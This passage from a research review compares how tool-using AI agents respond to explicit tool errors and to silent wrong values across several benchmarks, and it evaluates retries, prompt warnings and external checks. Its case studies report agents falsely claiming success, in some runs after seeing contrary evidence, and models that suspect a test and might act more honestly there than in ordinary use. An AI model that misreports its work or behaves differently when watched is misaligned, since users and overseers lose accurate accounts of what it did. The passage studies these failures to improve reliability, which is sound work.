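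The reply that gave the wrong payment type also contained information contradicting it, yet agents adopted the wrong type in only 59% of runs. So agents can respond very differently to evidence that arrives equally early, probably because some contradictions are easier to recognize than others.

When the item option was altered, agents adopted the wrong option in 15 of 25 runs where evidence arrived in time and in 32 of 33 where it arrived late. Under a stricter rule for including cases, the counts were 6 of 13 and 16 of 16. Late evidence also helped less here than in the booking cases, as 20 of the 32 agents that had adopted the wrong option still maintained it at the end.

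### False success without an injector

The suppressed write is realistic, because ordinary software can also report success without doing the work. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied command-line programs that ask a question before they act. For example, `rm -i` asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. If the harness has closed the program's input, nobody can answer, so the program leaves the file in place but can still return status 0, the code for success.

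With closed input, 18 of 156 such commands (11.5%) returned status 0 without doing what was requested. Seven of the eight harnesses in the study close the input when no terminal is attached. Across five models, agents falsely claimed success 34 times with closed input, and 9 times when the harness kept the input open and told them what the program was waiting for.

Agents also falsely claim success when no tool has misled them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36%), the agent's last message claimed it had completed an action. This happened in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can also use tools and check the result.

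This fits the idea that evidence helps more when the agent doesn't have to decide to look for it. In telecom, the customer can report that the phone still doesn't work. But Advani had only one such environment, with 15 false claims, and telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways. The labels are also rough, because a program assigned them from the wording of the last message in failed runs. An agent that changed a booking to the wrong flight could also count as having falsely claimed success.

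### When failing to look is a fault

Each case in SSCBench gave the agent a chance to check, so one could argue that an agent that never checks is also at fault and deserves a bad score either way. Whether it should have checked depends on what it knew about the tool, how much effort the check would have taken, and whether the check would have worked.

In the suppressed-write cases, the documentation stated that a success message meant the tool had saved the change. An agent that believed the message was therefore using the tool as documented. A developer may still want the agent to reread every booking, but then the instructions should include that requirement.

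The opposite holds for a machine that deposits thin layers of metal to make X-ray mirrors. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) explains that the machine's control software reports success as soon as it accepts a command, whether or not the command takes effect. In one case, the software accepted a command in the wrong format and discarded it, so the caller believed a power supply was on when it was off. An agent that knows how this interface works but doesn't read the device's state is clearly at fault.

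The user can also ask the agent to check the result. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, told agents to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. The experiment used a real data service in which copies take time to spread. In 23 of the 56 runs without an injected fault, the file missed the 30-second deadline, and agents reported success in 21 of those 23 runs.

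| What lay behind the false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent read that nothing was at the target site and reported success anyway | 6 |
| It took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival | 5 |
| The file did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| It mistook the size of the whole folder for the size of the file | 4 |
| It didn't check | 1 |

Only one agent didn't look, while six disregarded what they read and nine relied on information that couldn't settle the question. By contrast, most agents that accepted the false success in the suppressed-write test had never seen the evidence. The request for confirmation may explain part of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

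*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs and also finds that agents failed to act on evidence more often than they failed to look for it. In 21 of the runs, a test that the agent had run printed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In only 5 did the agent fail to run the decisive test. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) similarly reports that agents that run experiments to reach a diagnosis usually encounter the evidence that would decide between explanations but often fail to act on it.

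A tester who scores only whether the agent checked would miss these failures. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that extract values from technical datasheets, and counts a run as a silent failure if the agent skipped its cross-check, even if the value is right. That is reasonable when the cross-check is part of the job, since the next value may be wrong. The paper's detector found all 50 runs in which the tester had disabled a required step. But the detector uses only the record of which tools the agent called, so an agent that checked the wrong document would pass.

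Checking the result of an action can help a lot. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose stored experience described an outdated way to use a tool. Among the runs that wrote data in the old way, 94 of 97 succeeded when the agent read the result back, compared with 1 of 184 when it didn't. The agents chose whether to check, so other differences between the runs may have contributed to this gap.

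Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the likely loss without it, as with the doubtful order totals. For a booking, one extra read is a small burden compared with a missed flight. Orzechowski and colleagues also tried a separate program that checked whether the file had arrived in the service and, if it hadn't, either waited or sent the agent back to work. This added 5% to 17% to the model costs of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. That may be acceptable for payments but wasteful for a task whose errors anyone can see and undo.

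A check can also mislead the agent. If a record is slow to update, the agent may repeat an action that already worked, as it may when the reply to a real write is lost. Mansoor and colleagues also point out this risk. In a stress test in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents made the opposite error and believed a failed repair had worked. A hidden process restored a database fault about once a second, and in 11 of 17 runs the agent reported a successful repair, each time after a test write succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. The agents needed to repeat the check over a longer period, but they may have had no reason to expect the fault to return.

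### Do models recognize an injected result as a test?

All these conclusions depend on the agent treating the tool result as real. If it suspects a test, it may check more carefully than it would for a real customer, or treat a contradiction as a flaw in the simulation and carry on. SSCBench's measures can't distinguish these reactions from ordinary care or carelessness.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 cybersecurity scenarios in a simulated environment. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other six models did so in fewer than 10%.

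These rates don't apply directly to a test with a single wrong refund total, because the whole environment was artificial. That gave a model many more chances to find an inconsistency than it would have if one value were false and every other result came from a working tool. The figures also count only suspicions that the model wrote down. Still, the gap between Astra and the other models suggests that testers can't assume a simulation that convinces one model will convince a newer one.

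Loud failures can also make agents suspect a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) gave agents an impossible task, and the agents that suspected a test most often inferred that it was about whether they would make up data. One agent, running GLM 5.2, noted that the proxy it needed was broken and listed inventing data among the behaviors the test might be meant to detect. An agent that has guessed this may report the failure honestly in the test but not in ordinary use, so the test would understate how often it invents answers.

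More realistic simulations can reduce the problem. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a model repeatedly criticized and refined the simulated replies before the tested model saw them. All four tested models then mentioned being in a test less often. A tester who injects a fault should also count such remarks in clean runs of the same task. If the agent suspects a test equally often with and without the false value, the environment is probably the cause. If it suspects a test only after seeing the false value, the cause is probably the injected result.

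## Loud and silent faults compared in the same experiments

Loud failures and silent wrong values are hard to compare across studies because the tasks, models and scoring rules differ. A few experiments have injected both kinds into the same tasks, and their results appear to conflict. In one, agents reached the expected end state about as often after a wrong value as after a timeout. In another, they recovered far less often from silent faults than from loud ones.

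### Errors and wrong values in the same 24 tasks

Kraishan selected 24 multi-step tasks and injected one of four faults:

- a timeout error
- a notice that a tool is unavailable
- an "unknown argument" error, as if someone had renamed a parameter
- a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Replacing 84.50 with 48.50 in the refund task changes the value by 43%, so it resembles the corrupted numbers these agents received. Six models ran 1,920 trials, 480 of which included an extra instruction to check each result.

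| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Tool unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Unknown argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials. The rate was almost the same for all three errors, although each requires a different response. This suggests that agents react to the error message itself. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and corrupted values, because both typically occurred at the second step.

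The gap of 32.5 percentage points between explicit errors and corrupted values probably understates the difference. Agents also treated 26.8% of correct results as problems, so they would have questioned some of the corrupted values even if those had been correct. If these needless doubts are independent of the fault, the corruption itself caused suspicion in about

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 44%

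of the remaining trials. The same calculation gives 88% for explicit errors. Both estimates are rough because Kraishan measured false alarms at the midpoint of clean runs, whereas most corrupted values arrived earlier.

Some corrupted values were also easier to catch than others. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is suspicious, as is a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it, but a share price that is 30% too low may give no clue that it is wrong. The 58.8% therefore probably averages values that the agents could have caught with values that they couldn't. SSCBench makes this distinction by requiring that counterevidence be available.

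### Why the end states barely changed

Agents missed about four in ten corrupted values, yet their end states matched a clean run almost as often as they did without faults. This is mainly because the score compares data in the environment and doesn't cover what the agent tells the user.

Suppose a customer only asks how much order 4471 cost. `get_order_total` returns the wrong amount, 48.50, and the agent passes it on. The customer has the wrong price, but every field in the shop's database matches a clean run, so the run counts as a recovery. If the customer had asked for a refund, the agent would have paid 48.50 and the payment record would have exposed the mistake.

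Let *d* be the share of runs in which the agent notices the wrong value, *r*₁ the share of those runs that end in the right state, and *r*₀ the share of the other runs that do. The end-state score is then

*d* × *r*₁ + (1 − *d*) × *r*₀.

If the agent only reports the value, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are both close to 1, and *d* makes almost no difference. If the agent pays out the value as a refund, *r*₀ is 0. An agent that notices 59% of wrong totals and corrects 90% of those would then pay the right refund in 53% of runs. If customers had only asked for the price, the same agent would score about 100%, even though it would tell nearly half of them the wrong price.

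This also explains why Kraishan's agents recovered about equally often whether they treated the result as a problem (55.6% of trials) or not (55.7%). The comparison combines all fault types, and corrupted values were both the least noticed fault and one of the least harmful to end states. Within each fault type, agents that noticed the problem recovered more often (odds ratio 1.51). The association weakened to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether noticing a fault helps. A better test would use tasks in which the agent has to write the value, or would also check the numbers in the agent's messages.

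Only an unavailable tool clearly lowered recovery, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the tool came back. It states that later calls behave normally after every fault, but also that retrying cannot restore a lost tool. If the tool did come back, many agents failed because they accepted the message that it was unavailable and never tried again. If it didn't, some tasks may have been impossible, and an agent that stopped and honestly reported the problem still counted as a failure.

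Each run was also limited to 15 tool calls. Agents reached this limit in 23% of clean runs and 32% of runs with an unknown-argument error, so some agents might have recovered from the error if they had been allowed more calls. In less than 2% of the runs with a fault, agents got stuck in a loop, making the same call with the same arguments three or more times in a row.

### Did reasoning models do better?

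Kraishan compared the six models in three pairs on the same tasks and faults. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and a model from the same family that answers directly.

| Family | Treated the result as a problem | Changed the next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning / direct | 82.0% / 88.2% | 75.2% / 70.8% | 66.5% / 68.3% |
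| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 78.6% / 82.5% | 74.6% / 65.9% | 38.9% / 42.1% |
| Qwen3, reasoning / direct | 67.5% / 84.0% | 92.6% / 74.8% | 44.2% / 46.6% |

Across 450 pairs of runs, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from 9.3 points lower to 4.5 points higher.

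The judge's labels don't establish that reasoning makes agents less observant, because the text the judge labeled may not have included the model's private reasoning. If it didn't, an agent that noticed the fault there and then tried something else would count as not having noticed. That would also fit the higher rate of changed actions. Kaynar and colleagues' tests suggest that reasoning can help, since agents gave more unsupported answers when they couldn't write out their reasoning.

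A changed action is not always an improvement. Kraishan counts the next action as changed if it uses a different tool or different arguments. After a timeout on a read-only call, the best response is usually to repeat the call exactly, which counts as no change.

Three pairs is also a small sample. Qwen3 accounts for much of both differences, and the Claude result for noticing depends on the method of analysis. About 1.8 times per trial, DeepSeek R1 wrote a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never ran.

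### Recovery in ToolMaze

Zhu and colleagues designed ToolMaze to test whether agents find another way to do a task after a tool fails. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 base tasks, divided equally among four levels:

1. There is only one chain of tools that completes the task.
2. At least one step has a substitute, such as a second weather service.
3. A different chain of tools can replace part of the original chain.
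4. The task is longer and combines several of these choices.

Each task runs without a fault and with each of the four combinations of explicit or implicit and transient or permanent faults, giving 2,000 cases. Every model receives the same prepared reply for a given fault. When several tools could do a step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so an agent can't avoid it by happening to choose a different tool.

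An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a transient fault, takes another valid path, or stops when no path exists, even if it doesn't complete the rest of the task. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models when their prompt warned them about tool failures.

| Persistence | Explicit error | Silent wrong value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
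| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |

The average difference is 37 points. Silence still matters for permanent faults, although the difference is smaller. Agents recovered from only 38.1% of permanent errors, so their recovery rate couldn't have fallen by 54 points, as it did for transient faults. In relative terms, silence reduced the recovery rate by 66% for transient faults and 54% for permanent ones.

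Part of the gap comes from the information in the error messages. ToolMaze's transient errors include "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and its permanent ones include "Tool Permanently Removed". An agent can tell from such a message that something is wrong and whether a retry is likely to help, but it can't tell either from a wrong value alone. Recovery isn't always desirable. The permanent errors also include "Access Forbidden" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", and ToolMaze gives credit for getting the result from another tool, which may get around a rule, as with the refused order total.

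### ToolMaze's wrong values are meant to be obvious

The silent faults in ToolMaze are easier to spot than a total of 48.50. A language model wrote them under instructions that common sense or basic logic must be enough to detect them, and that they should be "OBVIOUS when read by a human or AI". The instructions list nine types, with examples such as:

- a price of −50 dollars
- Tokyo's weather in reply to a request for Beijing's
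- a count of 10 above a list of two items
- a confirmed booking with no booking number
- a record updated before anyone created it.

For order 4471, a comparable fault would be a total of −84.50 euros or a reply about a different order. The nine models recovered from only 27.7% of transient faults like these, even after being warned that tools might fail. They would probably do worse with a plausible but wrong total.

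Zhu and colleagues attribute the low recovery rates to agents trusting corrupted results too much, but these rates don't measure trust directly. In one published run, an agent recognized that the data was corrupt and still called the next tool when it should have stopped. An agent can also recover without noticing a fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) points out that half of the silent faults affect only the first call, so any retry clears them.

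The available routes can matter as much as whether the fault is silent. These are the recovery rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with permanent faults:

| What recovery required | Explicit error | Silent wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, because no other route existed | 26% | 16% |
| Use a direct substitute | 61% | 46% |
| Switch to another chain of tools | 35% | 16% |

Claude recovered more often from a silent fault with a direct substitute than from an explicit error with no way around it. After the explicit error, Claude had all the information it needed to detect the failure but usually didn't stop properly.

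ToolMaze also measures the cost of recovery. Let *c* be the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, *c*\* the minimum number needed, and *s* equal to 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

cost = 1 − (*c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)) × *s*.

An agent that succeeds with five calls when four would do has a cost of 0.2, while one that accepts a wrong value and finishes in four calls has a cost of 1 because the task fails. Every failure has a cost of 1, whether the agent made no unnecessary calls or 20. The high average cost of silent permanent faults, above 0.7, therefore doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that agents make many unnecessary calls.

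### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that as models get larger, success without faults rises 3.66 times as fast as recovery does. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.85 points and recovery by 4.88 points.

Six models are too few for such a precise ratio, and they come from four developers and differ in training as well as size. Among the three Qwen models, neither measure improved noticeably with size. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B solved 41.5% of the clean tasks and the 397-billion-parameter version solved 42.0%. Their average recovery rates across the four faults were 29.5% and 29.6%. Much of the fitted trend therefore probably comes from differences between developers. A floor effect may also have flattened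 the line for recovery, because most of the six models, whatever their size, seldom recovered from silent faults.

A model that does well without faults may recover poorly from them. GLM-5.1 solved 76% of the tasks when there were no faults, but recovered from only about 10% of silent faults with the standard prompt. The effect of model size itself remains uncertain, as in Iannillo and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models.

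### Garbled and slightly wrong answers

In an earlier and much smaller experiment, *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) compared two kinds of wrong value with three faults in which the tool was slow or gave no answer. A "garbled" reply replaced the correct result with obvious nonsense, while a "slightly wrong" one changed a number by a random amount or altered a few characters. Each fault lasted for the whole run.

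The five tasks were simple, such as converting 150 euros to dollars or splitting a restaurant bill. Three models that are now old (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3) each ran every task three times with each fault, for 45 runs per fault.

| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer, no warning | Ran out of time | Reported an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
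| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Garbled value | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong value | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

(The paper's text gives 26 wrong answers for the last fault, but its counts for the three models add up to 24.)

The last two faults are both silent, but agents gave more than three times as many wrong answers when the value was plausible as when the output was garbled. After garbled output, they usually ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves. They could do this because the tasks needed little more than arithmetic, as in Sun and colleagues' calculator test. ToolMaze's instructions forbid agents from replacing tool results with their own knowledge, which may be why even obvious errors did so much harm there.

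The 28 runs that ran out of time provide little evidence about how the models handle failures, because the harness kept waiting and the model received nothing to respond to. In every successful run with this fault, the agent answered without calling the blocked tool. The fault tested whether the harness had a time limit and whether the agent needed the tool.

A loud failure can also lead to a silent mistake. One task was to work out how many years ago someone had discovered gravity. When an explicit error showed that the date tool was unreachable, the two GPT-4 models assumed that the year was 2023 and gave the user only a wrong number, with no sign of doubt.

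Iannillo describes the three models as equally vulnerable to slightly wrong values, but o3 gave 4 wrong answers in 15 runs, compared with 9 and 11 for the others. With only five tasks, this gap isn't good evidence of a real difference between the models.

### When the model's own reply is damaged

AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) provides only indirect evidence because it alters the model's replies instead of the tool results. Most of the systems it tested divide a problem among several model calls, so one call works with the damaged output of another. In MapCoder, for example, a planner passes its work to a coder, which passes it on to a debugger.

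The project's page reports that crashes, such as server errors and timeouts, did less harm than omissions, in which the reply was empty or incomplete. The systems detected crashes and retried, but passed incomplete replies on to the next step. Cutting replies short did the most harm, and existing diagnostic methods correctly identified it afterwards in only 4.3% of cases.

This resembles the difference between an error and a shortened item list, except that a retry may have a different effect. Asking the model again produces a new reply, but a refund agent that requests the item list again may get the same incomplete list.

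The AgentChaos package page calls wrong or garbled content the most dangerous kind of fault because it looks valid. Its own results don't support this for garbled text, which lowered pass rates by less than 7 points. Garbling replaces readable characters with nonsense, so it is closer to Iannillo's garbled values than to a believable false total.

In AgentChaos, MapCoder lost the most with all four underlying models, between 46 and 49 points on one set of coding problems, but the order of the other three systems changed with the model. A system in which models debate their answers lost the second most with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the least with GPT-5.2. The paper nevertheless claims that a system's design determines its robustness and that the designs ranked in the same order with every model. The only single agent with tools lost less than one point, though on a different benchmark, so the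 large losses may be more typical of chains of model calls than of ordinary tool-using agents.

### Noticing, responding and completing the task

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider separately whether the agent notices the fault, chooses a suitable response, and either completes the task or stops and admits it is unfinished.

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed the fault, at least when they said so, and found a large difference between errors and wrong values. The end-state score measured completion but missed false values that agents reported without changing the end state. ToolMaze mainly scored how agents responded to the fault. Responding to a wrong value is harder because the agent must notice it and then decide what to do without an error message. Iannillo scored only the final answer, so agents that could do the task without the tool looked robust. Errors and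 wrong values can therefore differ greatly in how often agents notice them but only slightly in the end states they lead to.

In Mazumder and Lia's experiments, agents passed on average 8.6 to 10 of 10 scenarios for each fault in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each fault in the data the tool returned.

The table shows what each fault tests in the refund task.

| Fault | Noticing | Choosing a response | Completing the task |
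|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error when reading the total | The message reveals it | Repeat the call | Usually easy after the retry |
| Permanent error or missing tool | The message reveals it | **Main test:** find a permitted substitute, or stop | Possible only if another route exists |
| Timeout on the refund | The message reveals it, but not whether the money left | **Main test:** find out, or repeat with the original key | The customer receives exactly one refund |
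| Broken or reformatted reply | Usually visible | **Main test:** read the new format, or ask again | Depends on whether the total is still there |
| Empty reply | Visible, but the cause is unclear | **Main test:** investigate, or admit that the total is unknown | Needs another source if the fault is permanent |
| Shortened item list | **Main test**, unless a count or notice reveals it | Fetch the missing items | The refund covers the whole order |
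| Obviously wrong total | Tests a basic check for sense | **Main test:** reject it and find another source | Depends on the available routes |
| Plausible wrong total | **Main test**, if contrary evidence is available | Check the invoice and decide which source to trust | The agent pays and reports 84.50 |
| False report of a successful refund | **Main test:** read the payment record | Repeat safely, or report the failure | The money arrives |

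Changing the task can change what a fault mainly tests. If the shop's instructions require the agent to compare every total with the invoice, a plausible wrong total tests whether the agent follows that instruction and what it does when the two amounts differ, rather than whether it thinks of checking.

Testing with one kind of fault cannot replace testing with the other. Explicit errors were the most common failure in the problem reports that Iannillo and colleagues collected, and wrong or invalid content without an error made up only 19.1%. That share is probably too low, because people can report only the wrong values they notice.

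To find out why an agent fails when a fault is silent, a tester can rerun the same case with a note that the total is wrong. Suppose the agent pays the right refund in 30 of 100 runs without the note and in 85 with it. Most of its failures then come from not noticing the error. If it succeeds in only 35 runs with the note, it has trouble finding the right total or acting on it, and better detection alone would help little.

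## Which remedies work for which fault

To test whether a remedy repairs the failure it was meant for, Mazumder and Lia use AgentCheck to rerun the agent with the remedy in place and the same fault at the same call. They tried three remedies on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of their agents: a wrapper that repeats failed calls, schema-aware handling of replies, and a filter that removes hidden instructions from tool output. The table shows how many of ten scenarios the agent passed for each fault.

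| Fault | No remedy | Retry | Schema handling | Instruction filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| API error | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Permission refusal | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Renamed or missing field | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Stale value | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Conflicting values | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With retries, the agent passed every scenario that involved an explicit error. The wrapper intercepts the timeout and repeats the call, so the model receives only the real reply. The model itself handles timeouts no better than before.

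The perfect score for permission refusals is probably inflated. AgentCheck alters only one call, so the repeated call reaches a working tool, whereas a real refusal usually persists.

Differences of two or three scenarios mean little here. Without any remedy, the same agent passed eight of the API-error scenarios in Mazumder and Lia's main comparison but only five in this one. Adding the instruction filter appeared to raise the number passed from five to ten, although the filter has nothing to do with API errors.

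None of the remedies helped much with stale, conflicting or off-topic results. With all three remedies switched on, the agent passed 3 stale, 5 conflicting and 4 off-topic scenarios. Passes in the empty-result scenarios rose more, from 1 to 7, probably because a program can recognize an empty reply by its form.

### Why a retry can't fix an unnoticed error

In one stale-value scenario, the user asks for the most recent population of India. The tool returns 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Llama reported 1.21 billion as the current population, although it mentioned the census year. DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out that the census was out of date and added the newer estimate. The retry wrapper did nothing because the tool's reply had no error code, even though the census year in the reply showed that the figure was old.

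If a fault triggers a retry with probability *q*, and the second call returns the right value with probability *s*, retries repair a share *q* × *s* of the faults. An error message makes *q* close to 1. When `get_order_total` returns 48.50 euros instead of 84.50 for order 4471, the retry wrapper receives a normal reply, so *q* is 0 and the fault goes unrepaired, even if a second call would have returned 84.50.

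A developer could make the wrapper read every total twice and take a third reading if the first two disagree. This doubles the number of reads even when nothing is wrong, and it works only for transient faults in read-only tools.

### Warnings in the prompt

A warning is meant to make the agent notice errors that the harness can't detect. Sun and colleagues tried three kinds in their test with a broken calculator. The first was a disclaimer that the tool was sometimes wrong, with a request to verify its output. The second added a confidence score to the disclaimer. The third was a checklist covering the sign, magnitude, last digit and all the digits. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved when it also had to reason step by step.

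| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The plain disclaimer came within five points of the best warning for every model, even though the confidence score and the checklist should have had an advantage. Sun and colleagues calculated the score from the distance between the calculator's output and the right answer, which no real tool could do, and they wrote the checklist to match the errors they had injected.

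The disclaimer probably worked by getting models to do the sum themselves. GPT-3.5 seems to have been doing this already when the prompt included worked examples, and in that case the disclaimer added only two points.

Zhu and colleagues used a longer warning in ToolMaze. In their failure-aware prompt, they tell the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and ask it to check that fields are present, values are reasonable and types are suitable. They add that different tools may be able to do the same job, and tell the agent to stop and report any step that no tool can complete. The table shows, for seven of the nine models, the share of tasks completed when tools silently returned wrong values.

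| Model | No fault | Transient: standard prompt | Transient: warning | Permanent: standard prompt | Permanent: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.00% | 25.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 8.00% | 14.75% | 8.50% | 17.00% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.25% | 4.75% | 11.25% | 4.75% | 8.25% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00% | 3.25% | 9.50% | 2.25% | 6.00% |
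| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.50% | 6.25% | 7.50% | 4.50% | 5.00% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 9.50% | 9.25% | 7.25% | 9.00% |

Gemini gained 36.5 points and MiniMax gained nothing, although both received the same warning and the same transient faults. Even Gemini remained far below its fault-free score. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since the paper's two fault-free scores for each model differ by up to 3.5 points.

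The warning must have helped agents through its advice on what to do next, as well as by helping them notice faults, because it also raised success with explicit errors, which agents have no trouble seeing. Gemini's success rate with permanent explicit errors rose from 30% to 42.5%, and Claude's with transient explicit errors rose from 49% to 75.5%.

Kraishan added one line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The test covered the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents treated 60.6% of corrupted values as a problem without the line and 59.6% with it. Recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

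With about 95 corrupted values in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 14 points either way. Kraishan's result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one as large as Gemini's in ToolMaze.

### Why some warnings worked better than others

Kraishan suggests that a general instruction becomes less effective during a long task. Sun and colleagues' models had only one result to judge, while Kraishan's agents had to notice the error while carrying out a plan. ToolMaze's results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Its warning helped several models a lot, even though its tasks take 5 to 15 tool calls, which is comparable to the median of 7 in Kraishan's reference solutions.

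The wording may matter more. Kraishan's line contains no warning that a tool might return false data and no advice on handling a suspicious result. The prompt in both conditions also included an instruction to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have encouraged agents to carry on. But a more specific warning isn't always better, as the calculator checklist showed.

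The most convincing explanation is that a warning helps only if the agent can find evidence of the error. Sun and colleagues' models could redo the sum, and Zhu and colleagues used obviously wrong values, such as a negative price. Many of Kraishan's altered numbers were plausible, and nothing in the conversation contradicted them. Even without a warning, those agents may have noticed most of the errors they could detect. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction never to invent a value also failed when nothing indicated that data was missing.

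MiniMax's results show that the model also matters, and Kraishan tested the extra line on only one model family. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to give the same models the same warning in short and long tasks, with both obvious and plausible errors. None of the three studies did this.

A warning can also make an agent doubt correct results. Kraishan checked for this, but Zhu and colleagues describe using their warning only in runs with a fault, so their results may miss this effect. Suppose a warning makes the refund agent check 60% of wrong totals instead of 30%, but also 15% of correct totals instead of 5%. If 1% of 10,000 totals are wrong, the agent checks 30 more wrong totals and 990 more correct ones. If every check finds the right total and each error would have cost 50 euros, the warning prevents 1,500 euros in losses. The 1,020 extra checks cost about 10 euros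 if the agent reads invoices for one cent each, but 2,040 euros if an employee does them for 2 euros each.

In ToolBench-X, Tian and colleagues gave agents that ran into difficulty hints aimed at the particular hazard. The agents then completed many tasks they had previously failed. Extra rounds of reflection and reasoning helped less. Many of these agents could apparently recover once they knew what was wrong.

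Such hints are hard to use outside a test, because whoever writes the hint has to know the fault. "This service now returns amounts in cents" would help the refund agent, but a developer who knew that could correct the tool's description instead. Hints are a practical remedy only if another program can diagnose the fault first.

### Checks outside the model

A program can check a tool result before the model acts on it, or check the effect of an action afterwards. Here is how four common checks would work for order 4471.

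| Check | Rule | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The reply has a `total`, and it is a number | `{}`, broken JSON | 48.50, or 8450 in cents |
| Range check | The total is between 0 and 500 euros | −84.50, or 8450 in cents | 48.50 |
| Second source | The total matches the invoice | 48.50, if the invoice is right | An error that the invoice shares |
| Read-back after a write | The payment record shows the refund | A success message without a payment | A refund of the wrong amount that the agent requested |

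*Schema validation* checks a reply against a written description of its expected fields and their types. It can reject a reply that the model would have understood, such as one in which `total` has become `gross`. In Mazumder and Lia's test, Llama passed all ten scenarios with renamed or missing fields without help, so schema handling could not improve on that result.

A *range check* needs limits that suit the business. A limit of 500 euros stops the 8,450-euro refund, but it also stops a genuine refund to a school that returns twenty kettles at 48.50 euros each. Rules that compare fields can be more precise. If the reply lists both the kettle and the toaster, a rule that the prices must add up to the total will catch the false total of 48.50 euros. If the toaster is missing from the list too, the kettle's price equals the false total and the reply passes the check.

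For stale values, Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps or setting a policy on how recent a source must be. Either would have stopped the 2011 census figure, provided the tool reported when the data was collected. If a cache puts today's date on last week's value, that value will still pass the check.

A *second source* helps only with errors it doesn't share. Suppose 60% of wrong totals come from the shop's database, which also supplies the invoices, and 40% come from the order service. Comparing the total with the invoice can then catch at most 40% of the errors.

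When the two sources disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. In ToolBench-X's tasks with conflicting sources, the agent has to check that each source is complete, convert the values to the same format and resolve the contradiction. The majority answer isn't necessarily correct. All twelve models failed most of these tasks, so unless a harness has a clear rule for choosing, it should hold the refund and ask a person when the order and invoice disagree.

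A *read-back* reads the record after a write to see whether the change happened. It is the most direct way to catch a false success message, but it can miss a wrong value that the agent used in the write. If the agent has already accepted the false total and requested a refund of 48.50, the record will correctly show 48.50 and the check will pass. To catch the error, the program would have to compare the payment with an independent record of what the customer paid. After a timeout, a read-back can also come too early, as it did in Li's experiments with late writes.

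### Self-healing orchestrators

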